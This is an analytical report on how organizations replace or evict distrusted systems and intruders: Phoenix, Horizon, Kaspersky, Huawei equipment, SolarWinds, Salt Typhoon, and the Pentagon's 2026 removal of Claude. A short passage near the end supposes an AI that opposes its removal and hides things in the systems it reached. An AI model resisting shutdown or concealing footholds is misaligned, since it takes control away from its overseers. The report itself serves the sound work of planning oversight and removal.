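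The Air Force made a much smaller repair to the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which helps send orders to US nuclear forces. In 2016 GAO reported that the network still ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer from the 1970s, and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. Spare parts were hard to find. The Air Force planned to update the storage by the end of fiscal year 2017. It finished replacing the floppy disks with secure solid-state storage in June 2019 but kept the network itself. Officials saw some advantage in the system's age, since it had no internet connection for a hacker to use.

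Even this narrow change took almost two years longer than planned, although technicians could test the new storage by checking that it returned exactly the data they had put in. Replacing one AI model with another would be harder to test, because the new model would answer many of the same questions differently and staff would have to decide which differences mattered.

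## When the old way of working no longer exists

The Pentagon kept some old mainframes as a fallback after the switch to GCCS, and the satellite ground station had a manual backup. Some organizations find they have no fallback. In 2016 Canada's government moved its payroll to a new system called Phoenix, after eliminating more than half of the specialist posts that the old system relied on, and then paid tens of thousands of people wrongly. Britain's Post Office had decided to stop using Horizon, its branch accounting system, but still couldn't in 2026, more than six years after a court ruled that errors in the software had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts.

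### How a fallback disappears

An organization can fall back on a manual procedure only if it has enough people who know it and enough forms and equipment to cover the workload. It can lose any of these without deciding to.

Suppose a supply depot has ten clerks who can each process 20 requests a day by hand. The depot installs software that checks stock and fills in the forms. A few years later it handles 2,000 requests a day with four clerks, because units have learned that they can order small amounts often. If the software fails, the four clerks can process 80 requests a day by hand, or 4% of the load. The depot would need 100 clerks to keep up. Two of the four may also have joined after the software was installed and never have filled in a form.

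Retraining those two would help a little, but the main problem is the growth in orders. The depot could have kept all ten clerks as a backup, but would then have lost most of the savings that justified buying the software. Experienced staff therefore tend to leave early in a project, often before anyone knows whether the new system works. Those who stay get out of practice, which researchers have also measured among people who use AI.

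### Phoenix: cutting the staff first

Canada's government decided in 2009 to replace its 40-year-old pay software. About 2,000 pay advisers worked alongside the software, doing much of the work by hand: they entered changes, answered employees' questions and corrected mistakes. They had to know a lot because the government paid 290,000 people under more than 80,000 pay rules, which came from over 105 union agreements and other contracts (Auditor General of Canada, *Phoenix Pay Problems*, 2017).

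The government expected the change to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year, mainly in advisers' salaries. It eliminated around 1,200 adviser posts in 46 departments and hired 460 advisers at a new pay center in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Many experienced advisers chose not to move there. The old posts were gone by early 2016, before Phoenix issued its first payments.

Officials could already see that the new center was struggling. Before the move, each adviser had handled an average of 184 employees' files, and the plan assumed 400 once Phoenix was running. In July 2015 the Miramichi advisers were managing about 150, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). At that rate, the 184,000 employees in the 46 departments needed more than 1,200 advisers, roughly the number of posts the government had cut. The center's backlog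 of pay requests grew from about 41,800 to 95,600 in the year to January 2016, while the old software was still calculating everyone's pay. Some of that growth came from departments handing over files, but the new staff were also slower and already complaining of overwork.

The software was also incomplete. Phoenix was a customized version of a package from PeopleSoft, whose software the Pentagon had also bought for DIMHRS. In 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was $155 million. The three executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, rather than ask for more money. Auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions due at launch and found 30 missing. About a fifth of the other 81 had failed a test, and the department had not retested them.

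The executives had planned to try Phoenix in one department first, which would have exposed many of these faults while the old system was still paying everyone else. They cancelled the trial in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch. Thirteen days before the launch, the consulting firm Gartner advised the government to start with a few departments that had simple pay needs and to run the old system in parallel. The executives did not consider this advice before going ahead. By then it would have been hard to follow, because running both systems would have given the overworked pay advisers even more to do.

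In January 2016, officials told the heads of other departments that delaying the launch was risky because the government lacked the money and advisers to keep the old system going. Waiting would probably have been difficult, but it was possible because about 800 advisers still worked in the 55 departments outside the pay center, and the government could have paid for more. The Auditor General of Canada concluded that the decision to launch was unreasonable given what the executives knew.

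All 101 departments and agencies were using Phoenix by April 21, 2016. The department in charge had finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the first group switched, and had never tested it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem. The plan mostly covered what to do if Phoenix stopped working, but Phoenix kept running and paid people the wrong amounts.

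About 30% of employees had a pay error in early April 2016, and 51% had one a year later. By June 2017, more than 150,000 employees in the 46 departments were waiting for the center to process a change or correction, and about 49,000 of them had waited over a year. Uncorrected overpayments and underpayments totaled more than $520 million. The department took four months to recognize that it had a serious problem and about another year to understand it. Meanwhile, new work kept arriving. When several unions signed agreements with back pay in 2017, staff had to process almost 40% of the increases by hand.

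Error rates also rose in the 55 departments that kept their own advisers, according to the Auditor General of Canada. The comparison is rough, but it indicates that keeping experienced staff was not enough once the old software was gone. Going back would have meant restoring that software, entering every change made since the cutover, and finding several hundred advisers who remembered how to use it.

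In 2017 the Canadian government expected repairs to Phoenix to cost $540 million over three years. The auditor general warned that they would cost "much more", according to paNOW's *Highlights from the fall 2017 report of auditor general Michael Ferguson*, and pointed to a similar failure in Australia that had cost over $1.2 billion in eight years. Canada's total has since passed $3 billion. It may become harder to track, because the Treasury Board has recommended that the government stop publishing the costs, according to *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement from the public service union PSAC. In 2025 the government chose Dayforce, another commercial product, as the replacement, but it was still using Phoenix in 2026.

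### Horizon: a court ruling and no removal

The Post Office signed its contract with Fujitsu for the Horizon software in July 1999. Subpostmasters run most branches as their own businesses, and they had to cover any money missing from the accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually believed the software. Computer Weekly reported in 2009 that subpostmasters were losing their livelihoods and sometimes going to prison over unexplained shortfalls.

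Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the software in the High Court case *Bates & others -v- Post Office* in December 2019. According to the Post Office's own *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, he found that the first version "was not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false discrepancies in branch accounts. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's records without the subpostmaster knowing. They had probably done so about once a day over the system's life, although the logs were too poor to be sure.

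The same ruling gave the Post Office a reason to keep Horizon for a while. Fraser found that the version in use by 2019 was far more reliable than its predecessors. *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), written by the Post Office's lawyers, describes this as the one positive finding. The court had shown that the Post Office was wrong to trust Horizon for most of the system's history, but not that the current software was unfit to use.

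But the Post Office had wanted to replace Horizon well before the ruling. It has paid more than £600 million to keep using the system since deciding to drop it over a decade ago, according to the BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon*. It extended the contract each time an attempt to replace the system failed.

| Attempt | Result | Extension that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement built by IBM, 2016 | Failed at a cost of £40 million | Four years, £107 million |
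| Move to Amazon's cloud | Abandoned | Two years, over £95 million |
| New Branch IT, built in-house | Abandoned | One year to March 2026, £63 million; another to March 2027, £41 million |

The figures for the IBM project come from Eastern Eye. According to Computer Weekly, the project was part of a plan to divide the Post Office's technology among several companies, with Atos coordinating them. King's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon* reports the cost of the extension after the Amazon project. The in-house replacement fared worst. Government reviewers rated it "currently unachievable" after its budget had grown from £180 million to £1.1 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*.

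The Post Office also could not easily hire another company to run Horizon. It did not own the code, so it had to rely on Fujitsu's assurances about how the software handled transactions. A Post Office contract notice from 2021 describes a new process for getting access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property, and the Post Office obtained some rights to the code in 2023. Even then, a handover looked difficult. The Post Office's March 2025 notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), describes Horizon as five systems in one, covering banking, other financial services, government services, mail and retail, all written in outdated versions of programming languages. The Post Office had a legal reason to stress these difficulties, because it was justifying an extension without competition, but its failed attempts suggest they were real.

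People who understood the problem also kept leaving. Of the ten senior executives in August 2023, only one would remain 13 months later, according to *First Witness Statement of Chris Brocklesby* (2024). Brocklesby, who was in charge of replacing Horizon, was one of those leaving. As far as Brocklesby knew, no board member had IT experience.

The Post Office did change how far it trusted Horizon. The version Fraser examined gave subpostmasters no way to record a dispute. By 2024 they could press a button to dispute a figure, and support staff would look for the cause. The Post Office published new defects that might affect branch accounts and reported monthly on Fujitsu's remote access. It had also stopped pursuing subpostmasters for unexplained losses, according to Brocklesby. These measures probably prevented a great deal of harm at much lower cost than a new system. They worked because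 a person could count the cash in the till and compare it with Horizon's figure. An intelligence analyst who doubts an AI's summary of 10,000 intercepted messages has no equally quick way to check it.

As of late 2026 Horizon had no retirement date. In November 2025 the Post Office published a second notice under the same title, extending Fujitsu's contract to March 31, 2027, and allowing for another six to 12 months. The notice put the contract's total value at £2.479 billion, nearly three times the original £846.7 million. Accenture has since agreed to take over running Horizon, but the Post Office said Fujitsu would continue until they had settled an exit timeline. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* suggested that Fujitsu might not leave until 2028.

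Horizon may outlast Fujitsu's involvement. OneView Commerce (2026) announced in August that it had won the contract for a new till system. In the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, managers said they would introduce the new tills in phases and were still working out the timetable. One of the replacement contracts could run until June 2033 if needed for the transition, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

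Nobody seriously proposed that branches return to the methods they used before Horizon. In 2024 Horizon ran 22,000 counters in 11,700 branches, and customers of more than 30 banks and building societies relied on those counters for cash. A clerk can record a stamp sale on paper but cannot check a customer's bank balance that way. The Horizon compensation schemes had cost more than £1.7 billion by 2026, but the older methods may not have been safe either. Lloyd (2026) reports in *Post Office scandal* that an investigation is to examine software that branches used before Horizon.

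### Keeping or rebuilding a manual skill

Organizations can sometimes recover a skill they have given up. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. It resumed the training in 2015 because officers worried that an enemy could jam or hack GPS. Resuming it was fairly easy because the knowledge had survived elsewhere. Merchant ships' officers still learned the method for their licenses, and governments still published the almanacs it requires.

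The revived skill is also a limited substitute for GPS, which is accurate to a few meters. A good star sighting places a ship within a mile or two, which is close enough to cross an ocean but not to guide a missile. The academy started with beginners' lessons, and an officer would need regular practice to get a reliable position from a moving deck.

Dutch elections are an example on a much larger scale. In 2006 campaigners showed on television that people could tamper with the voting computers used in most of the country. Less than two years later the government decided to go back to paper ballots and red pencils, so proof that the system was untrustworthy did lead to its removal. The return to paper was easier because volunteers can learn to count ballots in an hour, the number of voters had hardly grown since the country last used paper, and officials had months between elections to prepare.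 The Post Office had none of these advantages, and its counters had to open the next morning.

An organization can also recover control of software one piece at a time. The Post Office has been rebuilding the parts of Horizon that connect to the banks and the Royal Mail, so that its own staff can maintain them. This leaves it with less to replace later and helps it understand what remains. This approach is slow and requires the supplier to cooperate.

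### Bad management, and whether a military would do better

Both organizations were badly managed, so their failures may be weak evidence about dependence on software. The Auditor General of Canada called Phoenix an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". Fraser described the Post Office's "institutional obstinacy" in refusing to consider that Horizon might be wrong.

For Phoenix, the objection is mostly right. The executives could have kept the experienced advisers for another year, held the trial and delayed the launch. These steps required no new technology and would probably have cost far less than the repairs. But the dependence that followed was real regardless of who caused it, and by 2017 new managers could not restore the old arrangement just by making better decisions.

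Obstinacy accounts for the Horizon prosecutions and much of the delay before 2019, but it explains less of the delay since. After 2019, the Post Office was publicly committed to leaving Horizon and faced intense pressure, particularly once a television drama about the scandal appeared in January 2024. Poor management of the in-house project then added several more years. A better-run Post Office might have left Horizon by now, but it could not have done so within weeks of the ruling.

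Militaries have some advantages over both organizations. They expect enemies to cut their communications and jam their satellites, so they practise working without them, and the ground station's rehearsed backup shows that such practice can help. They train new people constantly, so they can include a manual method in that training. In an emergency they can recall reservists or order staff to work longer shifts, whereas Canada could not make its former pay advisers move to Miramichi.

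But the Navy let celestial navigation lapse too, even though it had good reason to keep it. Military staff also tend to change jobs every few years, so a headquarters could lose everyone who remembered working without an AI sooner than a civilian office would. Exercises usually simulate an outage of hours or days, when planners can postpone less urgent work. Removing an AI that planners no longer trusted could leave them without it for months, and they would have to do all the work by hand.

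A military could test how much work its staff can still do without the AI before they have to. For example, a headquarters could turn off the AI, and any software that depends on it, for two weeks during a realistic exercise and record how many supply requests or intelligence reports its staff processed. If they managed only a tenth of the usual number, commanders would know they had to add staff, reduce the workload or keep a second system ready.

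## Removing products and intruders that are no longer trusted

An owner may want to remove a product that works well because it suspects the product of serving a foreign government. Nobody suspected this of Horizon, which the Post Office kept for years after a court exposed its errors. Speed matters more when there is such a suspicion, because each extra day leaves the suspected party with access. Some of the usual safeguards also fail. The owner can't keep the old product connected as a fallback, and running it alongside its replacement reveals little if it works perfectly until someone abroad sends it an instruction. The product's logs may be false, so the owner needs evidence from elsewhere.

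### Kaspersky's antivirus software

Antivirus software can open almost any file on a computer, and users rely on it to warn them about spying. On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove products made by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The department feared that the Russian government could exploit the software's access with or without the company's help, according to SlashGear's *DHS Bans Kaspersky On Federal PCs Over Russia Fears*. Kaspersky (2017) denied having inappropriate ties with any government. But proving its good faith would not have answered the department's concern that Russia could exploit the software without the company's help.

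The order's text appears in *BOD 17-01*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian government networks. Agencies had 30 days to find the software, 60 days to write a removal plan and 90 days to start carrying it out. They then had to report every 30 days until they had removed everything, but the order set no deadline for finishing. Agencies also had to explain how they had searched, which gave Homeland Security some basis for judging a report of "none found". Their plans had to list any protection they would lose along with the software, such as spam filtering or encryption.

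Agencies had some warning, because GSA had dropped Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors two months before the order, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017). The order stated that removal might affect agencies' budgets but did not estimate the cost.

The order also left large gaps. It did not apply to national security systems or to certain systems at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products either, so an agency could remove every Kaspersky-branded product and still be running some of the company's code. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling any antivirus or cybersecurity products in the United States, this time without exceptions.

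### Huawei and ZTE equipment in telephone networks

Congress gave small telephone companies a harder job. Under a 2019 law, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reimburses them for removing, replacing and disposing of equipment that threatens national security, mostly from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The FCC approved $4.98 billion in estimated costs, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, leaving a shortfall of $3.08 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). At first the FCC could cover only about 39.5% of approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). A company that used the money to replace equipment at two-fifths of its sites would still have had the suspect equipment at the rest.

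Congress let the FCC borrow the rest in December 2024. The FCC raised the small companies' funding to 100% of their approved estimates in spring 2025 and gave them until May 8, 2026, to finish. It has since repaid the loan with money from an auction of radio spectrum.

Most of the companies missed the deadline. In December 2025 they had certified only 13 of 126 projects as complete, according to the FCC's *Seventh Report to Congress*. By June 15, 2026, the number had risen to 53, or 42%. The increase suggests that lack of money had been a major obstacle, although the approaching deadline must have helped too. The share of equipment removed is probably higher than 42%, because companies with unfinished projects will have replaced some of theirs.

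Companies still had problems after the program was fully funded. In the latest status reports, about 35% had trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. About 15% reported labor shortages, about 15% blamed the weather, and 11% had problems with permits or site access. *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the FCC gave 26 participants more time in May and another four in June. In March it had rejected two requests because the companies had not shown specifically why they couldn't finish. Level 3, a network operator whose applications the FCC had originally rejected for lack of money, later received about 30% of its approved costs and has until May 2027 to finish.

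### Section 889 and its waivers

Congress also tried to keep Chinese equipment out of the companies that supply the government. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 covers Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, which make network equipment, cameras and radios. Part A stops contractors from selling this equipment to federal agencies. Part B bars agencies from doing business with any company that uses the equipment anywhere in its operations, according to JD Supra. A company that makes aircraft parts for the Air Force might have to replace the security cameras at an unrelated warehouse.

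Part B was due to take effect on August 13, 2020. The Director of National Intelligence gave the Pentagon a temporary waiver until September 30, then extended it for two years, according to PilieroMazza (2020), a law firm. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had argued that the department needed the time to keep providing for the military, according to another JD Supra article. Officials thus used national security to justify both the ban and the delay. But the waiver was fairly narrow. The original version covered only "low-risk, high-volume items", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Pentagon grants contractors two-year extension on Huawei ban*.

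The waiver ended on schedule on September 30, 2022, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). Agency heads' power to grant one-time waivers of their own had also expired. The intelligence director can still grant waivers, with no end date.

Contractors had to search their own businesses for the equipment, and the rules left them unsure what counted as "use" and how thorough a "reasonable inquiry" had to be. They also had to tell the government whether they used it, so the government relied partly on companies that could lose business by admitting they did. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in 2026 raised similar questions about what contractors use.

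### Why removing software was quicker

Homeland Security expected agencies to start uninstalling Kaspersky's products within 90 days. A year after full funding arrived, most of the telephone companies' projects were still unfinished. The comparison is rough, because it sets a planned start against actual progress, but replacing telephone equipment clearly takes more work. An administrator can search thousands of computers for a program and uninstall it remotely. Competing antivirus products that run on the same computers were already on the market. A telephone company has to order a new radio, wait for it to arrive, get permission to enter the site and send a crew up the tower, while customers keep making calls.

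Antivirus software also has few other programs that depend on it. Removing it makes the computer less safe, but the payroll still runs. Software that many other programs depend on can take longer to replace than a radio tower, and the IRS spent nine years converting two programs. An AI model that staff use over a network might be as easy to switch off as antivirus software, but finding something else to do its work could be more like the IRS conversion.

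The Kaspersky order was also narrower. It exempted some of the most sensitive systems and did not cover Kaspersky code inside other products, which is much harder to find than a standalone program.

### Evicting an intruder who has valid logins

An intruder can remain in a network after the product that let them in is removed. In 2020, hackers added malicious code to several versions of Orion, a network-monitoring product from the American company SolarWinds. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In December 2020, an emergency directive required federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion or power it down immediately, according to CISA.

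That was enough for some agencies, but at others the hackers had used Orion to get further into the network and had created ways to return that remained after Orion was removed. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (March 2021) warned leaders that the intruders might be "deeply burrowed" and that evicting them would be expensive and complex.

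CISA published its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* in May 2021, five months after the emergency directive. Staff following it begin by working out how far the intruder could have gone. This is difficult because someone using an employee's real login looks much like the employee. Staff list every login the intruder might have obtained, every system those logins could open, and any further logins stored on those systems. If they can't confirm that all the activity on those accounts was innocent, they have to assume the intruder obtained the most powerful access available on the affected server.

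Staff should finish investigating before they cancel any stolen logins. If an intruder has two administrators' passwords and staff cancel one on Monday and the other on Friday, the intruder learns on Monday that someone is looking and has four days to set up another way in. CISA therefore has agencies cut the network off from the internet once the investigation is finished, then carry out the remaining steps in a fixed order. It expected networks to be offline for three to five days. An agency that could confidently identify every compromised machine and account could disconnect only those.

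During the shutdown, staff rebuild any machine the intruder altered and change passwords and keys across the network. They also compare the software on network equipment with the manufacturer's records, because records kept on a compromised network might be false. Rebuilding can destroy evidence of where the intruder went. Security Magazine reported that the government told affected agencies to complete a forensic analysis and consult CISA before rebuilding, presumably for this reason.

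Before an agency reconnects, its senior leaders receive an assessment of the remaining risk and decide whether they can accept it. Staff then keep watching for the intruders, because this group had shown "extreme patience". Agencies had until July 16, 2021, to finish, or 90 days from discovering further intruder activity. CISA (2021) claimed only that the guidance would reduce the likelihood of an intruder keeping a foothold.

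Several days offline would be much harder for a command center than for a civilian office. Many military networks are already separate from the internet, so disconnecting them would not stop something running inside. Staff would have to isolate parts of the network from one another, which could interrupt the work commanders were trying to protect.

### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. It broke into at least nine major US telephone and internet companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, according to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). The campaign became public in 2024.

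T-Mobile seems to have caught the group early. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that after months of searching for suspicious activity, the company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system.

At the companies where the hackers had gone further, the FBI and CISA had no timeline in early December 2024 for fully removing them, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). The agencies also did not know the full scope of the attack, Fortune (2024) reported. In May 2025, an FBI official said in an interview for Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025) that the hackers were "largely contained", but that the bureau was waiting for the companies to say whether the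 hackers were completely gone. The official said the companies were still checking whether the hackers had created other ways in after the original one.

More than a year after the Salt Typhoon campaign became public, the government still had not agreed on whether the hackers were gone. In December 2025 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said intelligence agencies were giving "conflicting" assessments and added, "I believe they're still inside" (Washington Examiner, *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*, 2025).

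AT&T and Verizon said their networks were secure, and both had hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, to check. Senator Maria Cantwell asked for documents that would support this, but said in a February 2026 letter that neither company had cooperated (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Mandiant also refused to hand over its assessments after the two companies intervened, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026). The companies may have had a good reason, since a detailed account of their defenses could help future attackers. But without the documents, outsiders could not tell whether the networks were free of intruders or the companies had just stopped finding them.

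Warner and Cantwell had criticized how the companies or the government handled the breach, so their doubts don't prove that the hackers remained. The hackers could still have kept a few footholds even if they were largely contained, as the FBI believed. An intruder who is inactive for a year also looks like one who has left.

Intruders can also come back, because evicting them does not repair the weaknesses that let them in. A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks, but the agency withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to prevent the attack. That is uncertain, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness from the report for early reconnaissance but not to break in. Another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, built a new hacking network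 after a US crackdown, according to *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Checking that nothing remains

Equipment is easier to check because an inspector can go and look at it, but checking still takes time and cooperation. By June 2026 telephone companies had certified 53 projects to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment as complete, but had finished the FCC's closeout process for only 12. In May the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors into two sites. Each certificate covers only the equipment that was in the network when the company applied for funding.

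Sometimes no one can order a complete removal. Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC denied or revoked the US licenses of three Chinese state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found that this limited what the carriers could sell, but that the FCC could not make them remove their equipment or cut their network connections. The committee counted 143 active China Mobile network assets in US facilities, and about a quarter of the transmission equipment on China Telecom's US network still came from Huawei.

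The committee also found China Mobile's network in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers at least 192 times around the days when the campaign became public. It did not treat this as proof that the carrier had helped the hackers. The Next Web's *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (2026) quotes Marc Rogers, a telecom security specialist who agreed with much of the report but thought a wider program to replace Chinese equipment was unrealistic. Rogers compared it to bulldozing a city and building a new one. The committee's recommendations include the more modest step of requiring logging and monitoring of the equipment until someone removes it or makes it safe.

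Confirming that nothing remains can therefore take longer than the removal. Agencies could switch off Orion in a day, but those with intruders needed months to search their networks, and even then they could only estimate the remaining risk. A military that removed a suspect AI would similarly have to search the accounts the AI had used, the software it had written and the systems it could reach. If the AI had opposed its removal, the military would also have to consider that the AI might have hidden something. Commanders could not leave their networks disconnected until they were certain, so they would have to decide how much doubt to accept before reconnecting them.

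## Removing Claude from Pentagon systems in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic's AI model, Claude, from its classified networks while American forces were using it in a war. President Trump ordered the removal on February 27 and gave the Defense Department six months. On October 5, just over seven months after the order, the department said it had stopped using Claude. Seven months is quick for removing military software, but the department was replacing Claude with similar models from other companies, and Anthropic had offered to help. Removing an AI that had no substitute, or that its operators believed was working against them, would have been much harder.

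### The dispute and the designation

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should set the limits on military use of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked in fall 2025 for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in mass surveillance. The Pentagon answered that no supplier should be able to veto military decisions, and that existing rules already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared.

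On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Trump and Hegseth announced the ban on February 27.

Sources date the designation differently because it happened in steps. Hegseth announced it on X on February 27 and made the formal determination on March 3, the date on his letter to Anthropic. The company received the letter on March 4, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The Pentagon announced on March 5 that it had informed Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported.

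Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. A California judge struck it down under one of them on August 27, but an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other by two votes to one on September 25, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### What the Pentagon used Claude for

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. Mathews (2026) reported in Fortune that the main channel was Palantir. Palantir had built Claude into its targeting software, the Maven Smart System.

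Claude's main task was to find patterns in large numbers of intelligence reports and summarize them faster than an analyst could, according to a source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day in the war with Iran, with a human still in the loop.

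Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made a similar claim about speed. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person could now do it in four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the software, and neither speaker separated Claude's contribution from the rest of the system. But if the figures are even roughly right, a headquarters could not have gone back to planning by hand without ordering far fewer strikes, so it needed another model.

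Many of the Pentagon's programmers also wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters story in Air Force Times. Some of that software ran inside Maven, so Maven depended on Claude for some of its code as well as for its daily analysis.

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described the military's version of Claude as closer to a chatbot than an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks using software tools and its own access rights. Kahn said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places, and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

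That description may not cover every use. Reuters found developers who expected to lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Those agents might have been able only to search and sort information, which would fit Kahn's main point. Either way, Claude seems to have been used mostly by people such as analysts, planners and programmers, and by the automated routines they had built for themselves, and switching it off would not have stopped any missile battery from working.

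### How the deadline moved

Civilian agencies cut off access almost immediately. GSA suspended Claude on the government's shared AI service on February 27, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked it. By the end of the following week, Treasury employees could no longer use it. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable its version, and on March 2 it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency would normally do both before deciding to shut down a system. These agencies could probably act so abruptly because little of their essential work relied on Claude yet.

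The Pentagon gave itself longer, and its deadline moved twice.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Deadline it set or repeated |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | August 27 |
| March 6 | First memo from the chief information officer | September 2 |
| April 2 | Second memo from the chief information officer | September 29 |
| May 21 | Air Force issues its own order | None reported |
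| July 9 | Air Force Research Laboratory writes to contractors | September 1 for the laboratory's contractors |
| September 10 | Pentagon official says "about 90%" has moved | End of September |
| October 5 | Pentagon says use has ended | |

The March memo, signed by Pentagon chief information officer Kirsten Davies, gave military leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Companies had the same 180 days to stop using them on defense contracts. Only Davies could grant an exemption. A unit that wanted one had to show that the work was mission-critical and had no viable alternative, and submit a plan for limiting the risk.

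That rule is sensible because it makes a unit explain why it can't stop using Claude. It also requires one official to handle every difficult case.

The April memo was almost identical but restarted the 180 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*. It also left out the statement that Anthropic was an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The California judge had temporarily blocked one of the two designations a week earlier, which may explain the omission.

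Passing the order down took much of the spring. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, seven weeks after the April memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on July 9, more than four months after Hegseth's announcement. It asked them to report any use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1, to leave time for paperwork before the department's deadline. Some contractors had heard earlier, but a contractor that first learned of the date from this letter had 54 days to find and remove everything.

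Other parts of the military moved much sooner. On March 20 a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The Pentagon's final deadline was 33 days later than its first, while most replacements in this field have run years late.

### Hidden uses

Contractors could not always tell whether they were using Claude, because software companies build on one another's products and a customer may never see Anthropic's name. For example, a company that makes aircraft parts might use a scheduling program whose maker bought the search feature from another firm. That firm sends every search question to Claude through a cloud service. The parts company would have no contract with Anthropic, but under the laboratory's instructions it would have to discover this arrangement, report it and end it.

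The laboratory's contractors reported what they found through an online form, so the Pentagon was relying on companies to do their own searches, as it had under the Section 889 ban on Chinese equipment. A company that found nothing may simply not have asked its suppliers.

The search would have been even larger under Hegseth's original announcement, which barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Officials later limited the ban to work on defense contracts, so contractors could continue using Claude for civilian customers but had to keep that work separate from their defense work.

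### Getting replacements approved

Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Saunders had helped the military adopt AI chatbots and thought the change would be expensive and unproductive, so he was not neutral. But his estimate was plausible. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

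If the October statement is accurate, the Pentagon removed Claude in about seven months. This may partly be because Maven and the networks it runs on already had authority to operate, so officials had to assess a new component rather than a whole new system. The Pentagon also started early. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks.

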